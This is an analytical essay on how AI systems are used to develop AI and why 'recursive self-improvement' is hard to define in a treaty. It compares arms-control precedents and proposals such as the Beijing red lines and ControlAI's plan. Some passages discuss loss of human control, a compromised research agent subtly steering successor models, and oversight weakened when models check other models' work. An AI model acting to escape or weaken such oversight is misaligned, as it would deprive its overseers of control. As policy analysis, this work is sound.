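# Using AI to improve AI: the gap in regulation and the problem of defining recursive self-improvement in a treaty

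## How AI is used to develop AI

Automating AI research means having AI systems do research and engineering tasks that people used to do. Developers use existing models to write training code for new models, prepare their training data, and run and grade experiments. If this automation goes far enough, it could become recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits either automated AI research or RSI, and legislators wrote most AI law with other uses in mind. Researchers, lawmakers and governments have proposed limits, but all of them have difficulty defining which uses of AI should count, because AI has helped to develop AI for about a decade.

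### The stages of making a model

A modern language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters. A training process adjusts them gradually to improve the model's output. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the people who develop these models into two rough groups. Research scientists decide what to try and what the results mean, while research engineers build the experiments and keep them running.

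The work starts with choosing an idea, such as a different network design, a new source of data or a change in the training method. Researchers test the idea on a small scale and decide how much computing power to give it. AI systems can suggest experiments and help to interpret results, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

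The next step, turning the idea into code, is among the tasks where AI systems help most. A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs on its own, can write an experiment, find the bug that crashed it and try again. It is clearer how widely engineers use these agents than how much time the agents save. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

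Engineers then prepare the data. They collect enormous amounts of text, discard what is useless or harmful, and write further examples of the behaviour they want. Models now do much of the sorting, because they can read and rate far more documents than any human team could. Models also build practice material. An employee of a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day) told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in score on which a future model can practise.

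Training usually has two phases. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each error shifts its parameters slightly. In the second, it produces whole answers or attempts whole tasks, which are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Human raters once supplied most of the scores for open-ended answers, but another model can now supply them, so one AI system's judgements shape the next system's behaviour. In testing, models also write questions, grade answers and play a hostile user who tries to provoke bad behaviour.

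AI development also depends on chips and the low-level software that runs on them. This software includes kernels, short routines that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip and are repeated an enormous number of times in a training run. AI systems can rewrite kernels to run faster and propose changes to the chips' circuits. Toner and colleagues count chip design as AI research to the extent that it contributes to better AI, which includes work well outside the companies that train models.

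### Older examples

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, researchers at Google, published a method called neural architecture search, which automated design work that human experts had mostly done by hand. One neural network, the controller, generated descriptions of other networks. Software then built and trained each of these networks and measured its accuracy. That accuracy served as the reward for training the controller, which gradually learned to propose better designs.

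In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system that learned to place the large blocks of a chip in hours, a task that might take engineers weeks. Google used it on a generation of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains its AI models. Other chip designers have disputed whether the method beat the commercial tools available at the time. The dispute matters little for defining recursive self-improvement, because an AI system helped lay out hardware for AI either way.

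Model-written training material became common at the end of 2022. That December, Yizhong Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by people, had OpenAI's GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions, and then trained GPT-3 on the result. The same month, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. The company trained the model on the rewritten answers, then used a model's choices between pairs of answers instead of human ratings of harmfulness.

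Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a more general tool. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose altered versions, the system runs and scores each one, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which programs to include in the next round of prompts. The method works only where a computer can check the answer, but much of AI engineering can be checked this way.

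Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a simplified circuit that engineers accepted for an upcoming TPU. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by experts, and this saving of human labour may matter more over time than the 1% reduction in training time.

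Google Cloud now also markets the tool to other firms, and its users include two companies that are not trying to build a superhuman machine. The advertising group WPP used it to refine components of its AI models, and the chemistry software maker Schrödinger used it to make training and running models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast (Google DeepMind, 2026).

A treaty clause that simply forbade AI from improving AI would, read literally, have covered all of these cases. It would also have covered a practice that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, describes in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press story. He says people have for years used the last generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see using AI tools in research that people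 direct as mundane, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. A narrower ban needs a further test, such as how capable the assisting system is, how closely people direct it, or how much faster the work goes.

### The feedback loop

Most of the older examples lack the feedback loop that motivates the proposed limits. A better image classifier, for instance, did not improve the controller that had designed it. AlphaEvolve does have such a loop, since Gemini models propose its programs and those programs shortened Gemini's training, but only by 1%.

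The classic account of AI taking over its own development entirely is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

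I. J. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, but the present version does not require one. More capable AI can do a larger share of AI research, and that research produces more capable AI. Each new generation of models takes on tasks that the previous one had to leave to people, and nobody needs to identify a moment when the machine became ultraintelligent.

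Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop talked past each other about whether the loop speeds up, because they pictured it differently. In one picture, AI does an ever larger fraction of the work, the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far more, and each obstacle is overcome soon after it appears. In another, automation grows in the same way but returns diminish, so capabilities level off early. Others expect the tasks that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres, to limit the pace of everything else. Some expect progress to keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case research may move very fast while humans remain central to it.

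Evidence may not settle in advance whether progress will be fast or slow, because people who expect slow progress can treat each newly automated task as an easy one, while those who expect fast progress can attribute each failure to a missing piece of software. Concern is nevertheless widespread. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The group was small and was asked only what *could* happen, so the answers give little indication of how likely it is.

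Governments have reason to care about the use of AI to develop AI even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. If models improve faster, new abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons will arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards against them. People could also understand less of the research. Researchers already find it hard to follow everything that current systems produce, and Toner and colleagues expect heavily automated research to leave fewer results that a person can read and less time to read them. Company staff would then know less about a successor model, which is a later and usually more capable model that an existing one helped to develop.

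Errors can also pass from one model to the next. The AI Security Institute described how in a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. Models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, so companies use other models to do the checking, and any errors those models miss may affect later generations. Such errors can also be deliberate. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside a laboratory have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

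The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believes capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, though it remains "highly uncertain". Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress. Many of the institute's figures come from the developers.

### Terms a treaty would need

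Two working definitions help sort the cases. *Direct use* means that an AI system itself does work that changes a model under development, for instance by writing its training code, running experiments or producing its training data. *Indirect use* means that an AI system helps people, suppliers or tools whose work later contributes to AI development. Neither term has an agreed legal meaning. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel was used to train Gemini itself, which looks like direct use, while the data-centre schedule looks indirect. The redesigned circuit is harder to classify because adding it to the chip changed no model, but every model later trained on that chip may benefit.

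*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Much of the automation of AI research happens through internal deployment, since researchers often start working with a new model before its release. A rule that applies only from release therefore comes too late to cover this earlier use. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the related point that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

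*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the least settled of these terms. Fortune reports that some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others apply it only to AI that does the whole job autonomously. The AI Security Institute's primer also reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention. RSI began years ago under the broad definition, but nobody has disclosed a case that meets the narrow one. A treaty that banned RSI without defining it could therefore prohibit either a large part of ordinary engineering or nothing that yet exists, depending on the reader's definition.

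National law can work despite some vagueness of this sort because it applies to people and companies under one state's authority. A regulator can demand their records, a court can decide what an unclear word means, and the legislature can amend the text. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a limit on using AI to automate AI research that the United States could impose without necessarily needing an agreement with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later.

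A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and each state normally carries it out through its own laws and officials. Unless the parties set up a court or accept an existing one, no judge can settle what a word in the treaty means, and a dissatisfied state can withdraw or quietly stop complying. Suppose that American officials counted AI-written kernels as forbidden research and Chinese officials counted them as routine maintenance. Each government could believe that it was keeping its promise, and the Americans would have grounds to accuse the Chinese of cheating. Rivals also have a motive to read a loose term narrowly when judging their own work and broadly when judging each other's. A treaty's definitions therefore need to lead officials who distrust each other to the same answer about the same laboratory, using evidence that each side is willing to let the other see.

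## How earlier treaties defined forbidden research

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before, because much weapons research also has peaceful uses. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set limits according to how far the work had advanced. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons define forbidden work mainly by its purpose, and the chemical convention also lists substances and specifies quantities. The 1996 nuclear test ban prohibits any "nuclear explosion", a term negotiators chose not to define.

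### The stage of the work

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down nuclear warheads in flight. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build ABM systems covering their whole territory, because each expected to respond to the other's defences by adding more missiles. Each could keep two small sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. They also wanted to stop either side from doing so much preparation that it could build a larger system before the other had time to respond.

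Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists text) committed each party "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article IV allowed work on fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges. Neither article mentioned research, because a ban on it would have been very hard to verify. The Americans considered development to begin when a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts, left the laboratory for field testing. Soviet negotiators went along with this, but the two sides never agreed on a formal definition.

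The treaty therefore drew the line at activities the other side could observe. Article XII relied on "national technical means", chiefly spy satellites, and forbade deliberate concealment from them. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty, the American delegation listed events that it would count as testing "in an ABM mode", including flying an interceptor against a target that followed the path of a strategic ballistic missile. An observer could recognise such a test without knowing what the engineers intended.

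Radars needed separate rules because the same radar can warn of an attack or guide interceptors. The parties allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. They also restricted electronically steered radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. In 1983 the United States announced it had found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government eventually acknowledged the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

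The ABM Treaty was also unclear about new technology. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D adds that if systems "based on other physical principles" appear, the parties will discuss specific limits on them. Whether a laser was an ABM component became an important question in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and particle beams in space.

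According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, national security adviser Robert McFarlane introduced a "broad" interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on television on 6 October 1985. On this reading, Article II covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972. Newer technologies fell under Statement D alone, which restricted only deployment, so the United States could develop and test lasers in orbit. On the traditional, "narrow" reading, the word "currently" in Article II only introduced examples, and Article V covered mobile systems of every kind.

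Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the narrow reading made Statement D redundant, because Article III already barred deploying anything except the permitted interceptors, launchers and radars. He also said that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit the development and testing of future technologies. His opponents replied that the statement made an implicit rule explicit and provided a useful test, which was whether a new device could substitute for one of the listed components.

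The evidence for the narrow reading was stronger. In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function", and all but one of the American negotiators rejected the broad reading. But the letter's passage on future systems discusses only their deployment, which gave Sofaer's side some support. Supporters of the broad reading also had a practical motive. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that important projects needed long planning, which could begin only once the government adopted the broad reading as policy.

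Political decisions settled the dispute. Within days of McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading justified but promised that the programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Congress barred tests that the narrow reading did not allow. The Clinton administration later declared the narrow reading correct, "without regard to the technology utilized", in a letter quoted in Malamud's *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (1993). The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001 and left six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

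Even under the narrow reading, Defense Department planners justified some tests by arguing that the device was too weak to count as a component, or that its target was a satellite and not a missile. In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, soon to become national security adviser, suggested that they instead ask whether the United States would object if the Soviet Union ran the same test. His question would suit any rule based on a capability threshold, since engineers can learn a lot while staying just below the threshold.

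### The purpose of the work

A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine does much the same work as one that grows it for a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, separates the two by purpose. Article I, as quoted on the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, commits states never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify both the kind and the amount. Prophylactic purposes are those meant to prevent disease. The article also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Like the ABM Treaty, it does not list research among the forbidden activities.

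The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, which lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*. It forbids an item or activity based on its purpose instead of a fixed list. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb, and international inspectors have concluded that attackers used it as one in Syria.

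A rule based on intent does not go out of date, because it also covers substances invented after negotiators wrote it. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot observe intent and have to infer it from quantities, equipment, secrecy and the explanations they receive. A tonne of anthrax is hard to explain as vaccine research, but a few grams could be for either a vaccine or a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to draw such inferences. The Soviet Union helped found the convention, then ran a very large weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992.

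Defensive research raises the subtler difficulty of how much a protective purpose can excuse. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would spread an agent. American officials considered this defensive, while critics thought it amounted, or nearly amounted, to making a delivery device. The two sides disagreed about whether the purpose excused the work, even though they broadly agreed on what the agency had done. That same year the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and companies.

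### Lists and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on lists of chemicals as well as on purpose. An annex sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, and close precursors with little other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. Each schedule has quantities above which a government must declare a plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate.

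Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and textile dyeing, is also a precursor of mustard gas and is listed in part B of Schedule 2. The declaration threshold for part B chemicals is one tonne a year, and routine inspections begin above ten tonnes. If three ink makers use 800 kilograms, four tonnes and fifteen tonnes a year, the government must declare only the second and third, and OPCW inspectors can visit the third to compare its records with what is on the site.

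These thresholds make much of an inspector's work fairly routine, because instruments can identify a chemical by its structure, storage tanks have measurable volumes, and a plant must explain any missing tonne. But activity below the thresholds can still be illegal. If the smallest ink maker turned its 800 kilograms into mustard gas for a weapon, it would violate the general purpose criterion without reaching a declaration threshold. Chemists can also develop new agents faster than the convention's members update the schedules. The Soviet nerve agents known as Novichoks were on no schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The convention already banned them as weapons, but its members did not agree to add them to Schedule 1 until November 2019.

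The chemical convention therefore uses the general criterion, which is based on purpose, to define what is forbidden, and uses the schedules, with their quantity thresholds, to direct inspections.

### A term left undefined

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The American government told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic. A numerical limit would have encouraged tests just below it, and a list of permitted experiments could have revealed how weapons work.

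During the negotiations, the nuclear powers proposed exemptions for very small tests, with explosive force ranging from a few pounds to hundreds of tons. In 1995 the United States endorsed "zero yield". It understands the treaty to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction, however small, and to allow subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material but the reaction dies out.

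Large explosions are easy to detect, even if the treaty doesn't define them. Its monitoring network detects vibrations in the ground and oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. In 2006, while still incomplete, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a force of less than a kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). But if a test inside a steel vessel has the force of only a few kilograms of explosive, distant stations may be unable to distinguish it from ordinary activity.

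In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Russia denied this, and the United States published no measurements that would let outsiders judge. The treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it enters into force, and too few of the required states have ratified it, so the dispute over what happened remains unresolved. The meaning of the ban is also disputed. American opponents of the treaty have argued that Russia never accepted the American standard, though supporters point to Russian statements that it did.

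### Why AI research fits these models badly

A treaty that limits work by its stage needs an event that marks the end of research. Missile engineers had to take a prototype outdoors, but AI researchers can move from a small trial to a full training run inside the same data centre. A satellite may show the building and its power supply, but not what the chips are computing.

Purpose is no easier to establish. A faster kernel, like the one AlphaEvolve wrote, could cut the cost of answering customers' questions or of training a successor model, with the same code running on the same machines. The engineers who maintain a product may also work on its replacement. In biology, a stockpile far larger than any medical need is a warning sign, but a large AI company has an ordinary commercial reason to own an enormous number of chips, so quantity is much weaker evidence of intent.

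A treaty's list of forbidden items works best when those items stay recognizable. Programmers can rewrite a forbidden training method until it no longer matches its description, and they can copy a model without using up any scarce material. Chips and computing power are easier to count. The 2025 proposal *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies heavily on them and borrows from several arms control agreements. But no one can tell from a count of operations whether a person or an AI system designed the experiment.

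A ban that left recursive self-improvement undefined would also lack the obvious cases that the nuclear test ban relies on. Governments can disagree about whether a yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT counts as a nuclear explosion and still agree that a one-kiloton yield does. No comparable physical event marks the point at which AI assistance becomes self-improvement.

The greatest difference is that in AI the tool is also the product. A chemical plant is separate from the mustard gas it could make, so inspectors can allow the plant and forbid the gas. An AI company may sell banks and hospitals the same coding model that writes its training software, and the model's work may go into its successor. A government that wanted to keep the model on sale would have to restrict particular uses of it. Computers can log those uses in far more detail than a fermenter records what it grew, which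 gives inspectors of AI one advantage over inspectors of biological research. But the logs would also contain a company's research plans and code, and the United States rejected biological inspections in 2001 partly to protect secrets of that kind.

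## The first proposals to forbid AI from improving AI, 2023–2024

Campaigners and scientists wrote the first proposals to forbid AI from improving AI, and no government adopted them. Their 2023 treaty drafts relied mainly on limits on computing power. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval and help. Later that year, the campaign group ControlAI proposed a broader ban that would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.

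### Limits on computing power

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). They borrowed some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another unofficial draft from 2023. States would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers could build systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if they showed that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4, so the treaty would have banned a model that was already on sale.

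The draft defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in methods that makes advanced AI cheaper to develop or more capable. But no article restricts such advances, and the definition does not distinguish between advances by people and advances by AI systems. An AI system could legally redesign the training of its successor if the successor stayed under the FLOP limit and was not in a category that the treaty bans outright, such as human-level AI.

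Miotti and Wasil recognised that better methods would weaken their limit. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁴. Their proposal therefore had the parties review the threshold at least once a year. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from 2023, also called for thresholds that fall over time. Its four core components did not include a rule on AI doing AI research. If AI sped up AI research, a threshold could be badly out of date before the next annual review.

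Numerical limits need careful definitions too. An early reader of the draft complained that it never defined the "large concentrations" of hardware that states would have to report. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers do much of their large-scale training with numbers shorter than 32 bits. A government trying to evade the limit could argue that these lower-precision operations did not count. Later proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combined computing limits with restrictions on research itself.

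### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of limits meant to help governments coordinate. One limit, quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, would rule out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so building a separate successor would also break it.

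The words "able to" make this rule stricter than a ban on conduct. A developer would break it by building a system capable of improving itself without approval, even if the system never did so. That lets a regulator act before any harm occurs, but it requires evidence that a system lacks the ability. A model's failure to improve itself in a test is weak evidence of that, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

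The rule also requires both approval and assistance. A manager who authorises a project and leaves the model to finish it has given approval but arguably no assistance. The statement defines neither word and gives no method for deciding whether a new system's abilities are "similar" to the old one's.

The scientists called their list non-exhaustive and intended to build on it at later meetings, so it would be unfair to judge the text as a finished treaty clause. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes them presenting the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. The officials responded with enthusiasm, though a general principle is easier to support than a definition that would bind their own companies.

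### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes to stop anyone, for the next 20 years, from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people. The plan starts with national laws. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undermining those laws, and scientists would work on forms of AI that people can control. "No AIs improving AIs" is one of four safety conditions for the first phase. The others concern AI systems that could break out of their computing environment, systems whose abilities nobody can reliably bound, and systems with superhuman general intelligence.

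ControlAI used the same phrase in later briefs for lawmakers. The general version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes to stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The American version also aims to prevent runaway development outside human control. Developers would need a licence to train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the ban on AI improving AI would also cover smaller models. Under the general version, if a developer broke the ban, a regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal penalties.

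The scope of this wording is unclear. "Those not directly written by humans" could describe the systems doing the improving or the systems being improved, and "particularly" implies that the ban extends to other systems. The same briefs also task the regulator with prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement", which is much narrower. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for prohibiting "automated AI research". If an engineer spends a week directing a coding agent through experiments on a new model, the agent is helping to improve another AI system, but it is hardly improving itself autonomously. Whether it has automated the research depends on how much the engineer did.

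The breadth of the ban drew criticism as soon as ControlAI published the plan. Under an online summary, one commenter argued that the condition on AI improving AI added little protection beyond the plan's other three conditions, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A co-author of the plan replied that the policy covered only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. He or she said that this left most harmless software untouched and applied to "a very small subset of all AI activities".

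Another commenter objected that the definition seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because an optimisation process finds the parameters of all such models. The objection is strong. The definition exempts software such as spreadsheets, compilers and the handwritten program that adjusts a model's parameters during training, but it exempts little AI. It still covers the coding assistants and data-sorting models whose use in AI development is most in dispute.

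The definitions remained a problem. Longterm Wiki describes a project in which participants in a June 2025 policy sprint, run by Apart Research in connection with ControlAI, looked for weaknesses in the plan and tried to define its vague terms more precisely.

### Who does the work, and on which model

These proposals mix four tests: whether an AI system or a person does the work, which model the work changes, how directly the work contributes to the trained model, and whether a person approved it. The tests can give different results for the same project.

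An engineer might need ten lines of code to remove duplicate pages from a training set. ControlAI's wording appears to forbid the code if a coding assistant writes it, but not if she writes the same lines herself, because then no AI system has improved anything. An inspector could not tell the two cases apart by reading the program and would need records of how it was written. Many real cases fall in between, such as when the engineer types half a line and the assistant completes it.

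A test based on whether an AI changes itself or another system would separate some of the older examples of AI-assisted development. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on instructions that GPT-3 had generated, so the model contributed to its own improvement. The controller in Zoph and Le's neural architecture search designed other networks. A ban on AI improving itself might cover the first case but would miss the second, while a ban on AI improving other systems would do roughly the reverse. ControlAI's briefs address both kinds of improvement.

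The Beijing statement also covers new systems, but only those of similar or greater ability. If a large model, without human approval, trained a weaker model small enough to run on a phone, this would seem to fall outside the Beijing rule unless the small model counted as a copy. ControlAI's wording would forbid it, although a weaker model is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion. But developers can later enlarge a small model or use its design in a bigger one, so present ability is an imperfect guide to risk.

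Deciding what counts as a single system is also difficult. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, proposes restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that involves a person. It lists several problems with this idea, including that engineers can combine systems that lack this ability into a larger system that has it. For example, two models could write training data for each other without either modifying itself. The essay also notes that a language model can change its behaviour through memory without changing its parameters. A research agent that keeps notes on failed experiments may do better work the next day, but a rule based only on parameter changes would not count this as an improvement.

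### Human approval

An approval rule is appealing because it directly targets the loss of human control. Engineers could keep their coding assistants as long as someone remained responsible for each important change, and companies could record approvals for inspectors to examine. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, relies on a similar idea when he proposes forbidding systems that can "autonomously self-improve". He first posted the essay in 2023.

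The rule's effect depends on what the person approves. A developer might require a signature for every change to the training code, for every experiment or just for the project as a whole. If an agent makes 300 code changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 50 hours of human work per day, so a company would need a team of reviewers for this one agent. If a director signs one authorisation for a six-month project, the company has explicit human approval for tens of thousands of changes that nobody has read.

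Companies can reduce the work of human review by having another model check the changes and send only the suspicious ones to a person. This may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, but the checking model then makes most of the decisions. A treaty would have to specify which decisions a person may not delegate and what that person has to understand before making them.

Even careful approval of each step does not limit how fast AI improves. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, an older classification, includes human-in-the-loop improvement and self-improving organisations among its types of self-improvement. The self-improving system can then be the whole company, including its staff and its models. If its researchers approve every step, the company complies with the Beijing rule but may still produce better models at an accelerating rate. The approvals provide real protection for someone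 who fears that AI will escape human direction, but they do little for someone who fears that new abilities will arrive faster than governments can prepare for them.

The Beijing statement seems to allow any human to give approval, including an employee whose bonus depends on finishing the model quickly. A foreign government might accept that the employee's signature is genuine but doubt that the employee was free to refuse. Requiring approval from an outside official would help, but the official would need access to the company's research plans, and one official could not review hundreds of changes a day either.

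### Direct and indirect use

The last of the four tests is how directly the AI contributes to the trained model. Its main advantage is that it exempts ordinary tools. Almost any use of AI could eventually help AI development, for example if a translation program helps a chip factory's staff read a manual or a chatbot drafts an electricity contract for a data centre. Few governments would ban such uses, and no inspector could track them all. A rule limited to direct use would apply mainly to work inside AI laboratories, such as writing training code or producing training data, where there are fewer organisations to watch and better records.

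The "found systems" reply does not supply this limit, because it concerns how developers made the assisting AI, and a found system can help very indirectly, as the translation program does. The word "directly" in ControlAI's briefs does not supply it either, because it refers to how people wrote a system. ControlAI's licensing scheme would partly address the problem by automatically approving applications built on a licensed model if they involved no significant upgrade in capability. This test depends on the effect of a change instead of its distance from the model. It would exempt most customers' products, but it gives little guidance on a laboratory's internal tools, each of which might have only a small effect.

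Ten independent improvements of 7% each would nearly double a developer's efficiency (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), about as large a gain as one direct contribution that doubled it. AlphaEvolve is a real example on a smaller scale. If Google shared the computing capacity recovered by the scheduling rule evenly among all its activities, Gemini's training would have gained about 0.7% indirectly, not far below the 1% it gained directly from the faster kernel. A treaty that forbade the kernel and allowed the schedule would have drawn a clear line, but it would have treated two benefits of similar size differently.

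Coding assistants cause a different problem, since the same assistant can be used both to improve AI and for unrelated work. An engineer may ask it to repair the program that loads training data and then the program that books meeting rooms. She can usually tell the difference from context, but an inspector who sees only a log of code changes may not. Whether a use counts as improving AI can also change over time. A volunteer might use an assistant to speed up a free mathematical library, which changes no model that day. If a laboratory uses the library in a training run a month later, the volunteer's work has contributed to a model, although the volunteer never intended it to and the assistant did nothing further.

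Developers could exploit a distinction between direct and indirect use of AI. A laboratory that may not use AI to produce training data could buy the data from a supplier that uses the same AI. Officials could close that gap by counting purchased training data as direct use, but they would then have to decide whether to cover software suppliers, chip designers and the suppliers' own suppliers. Companies would move work to whichever suppliers the rule left out, but a rule that covered every contribution would also regulate the ordinary tools that the distinction was supposed to exempt.

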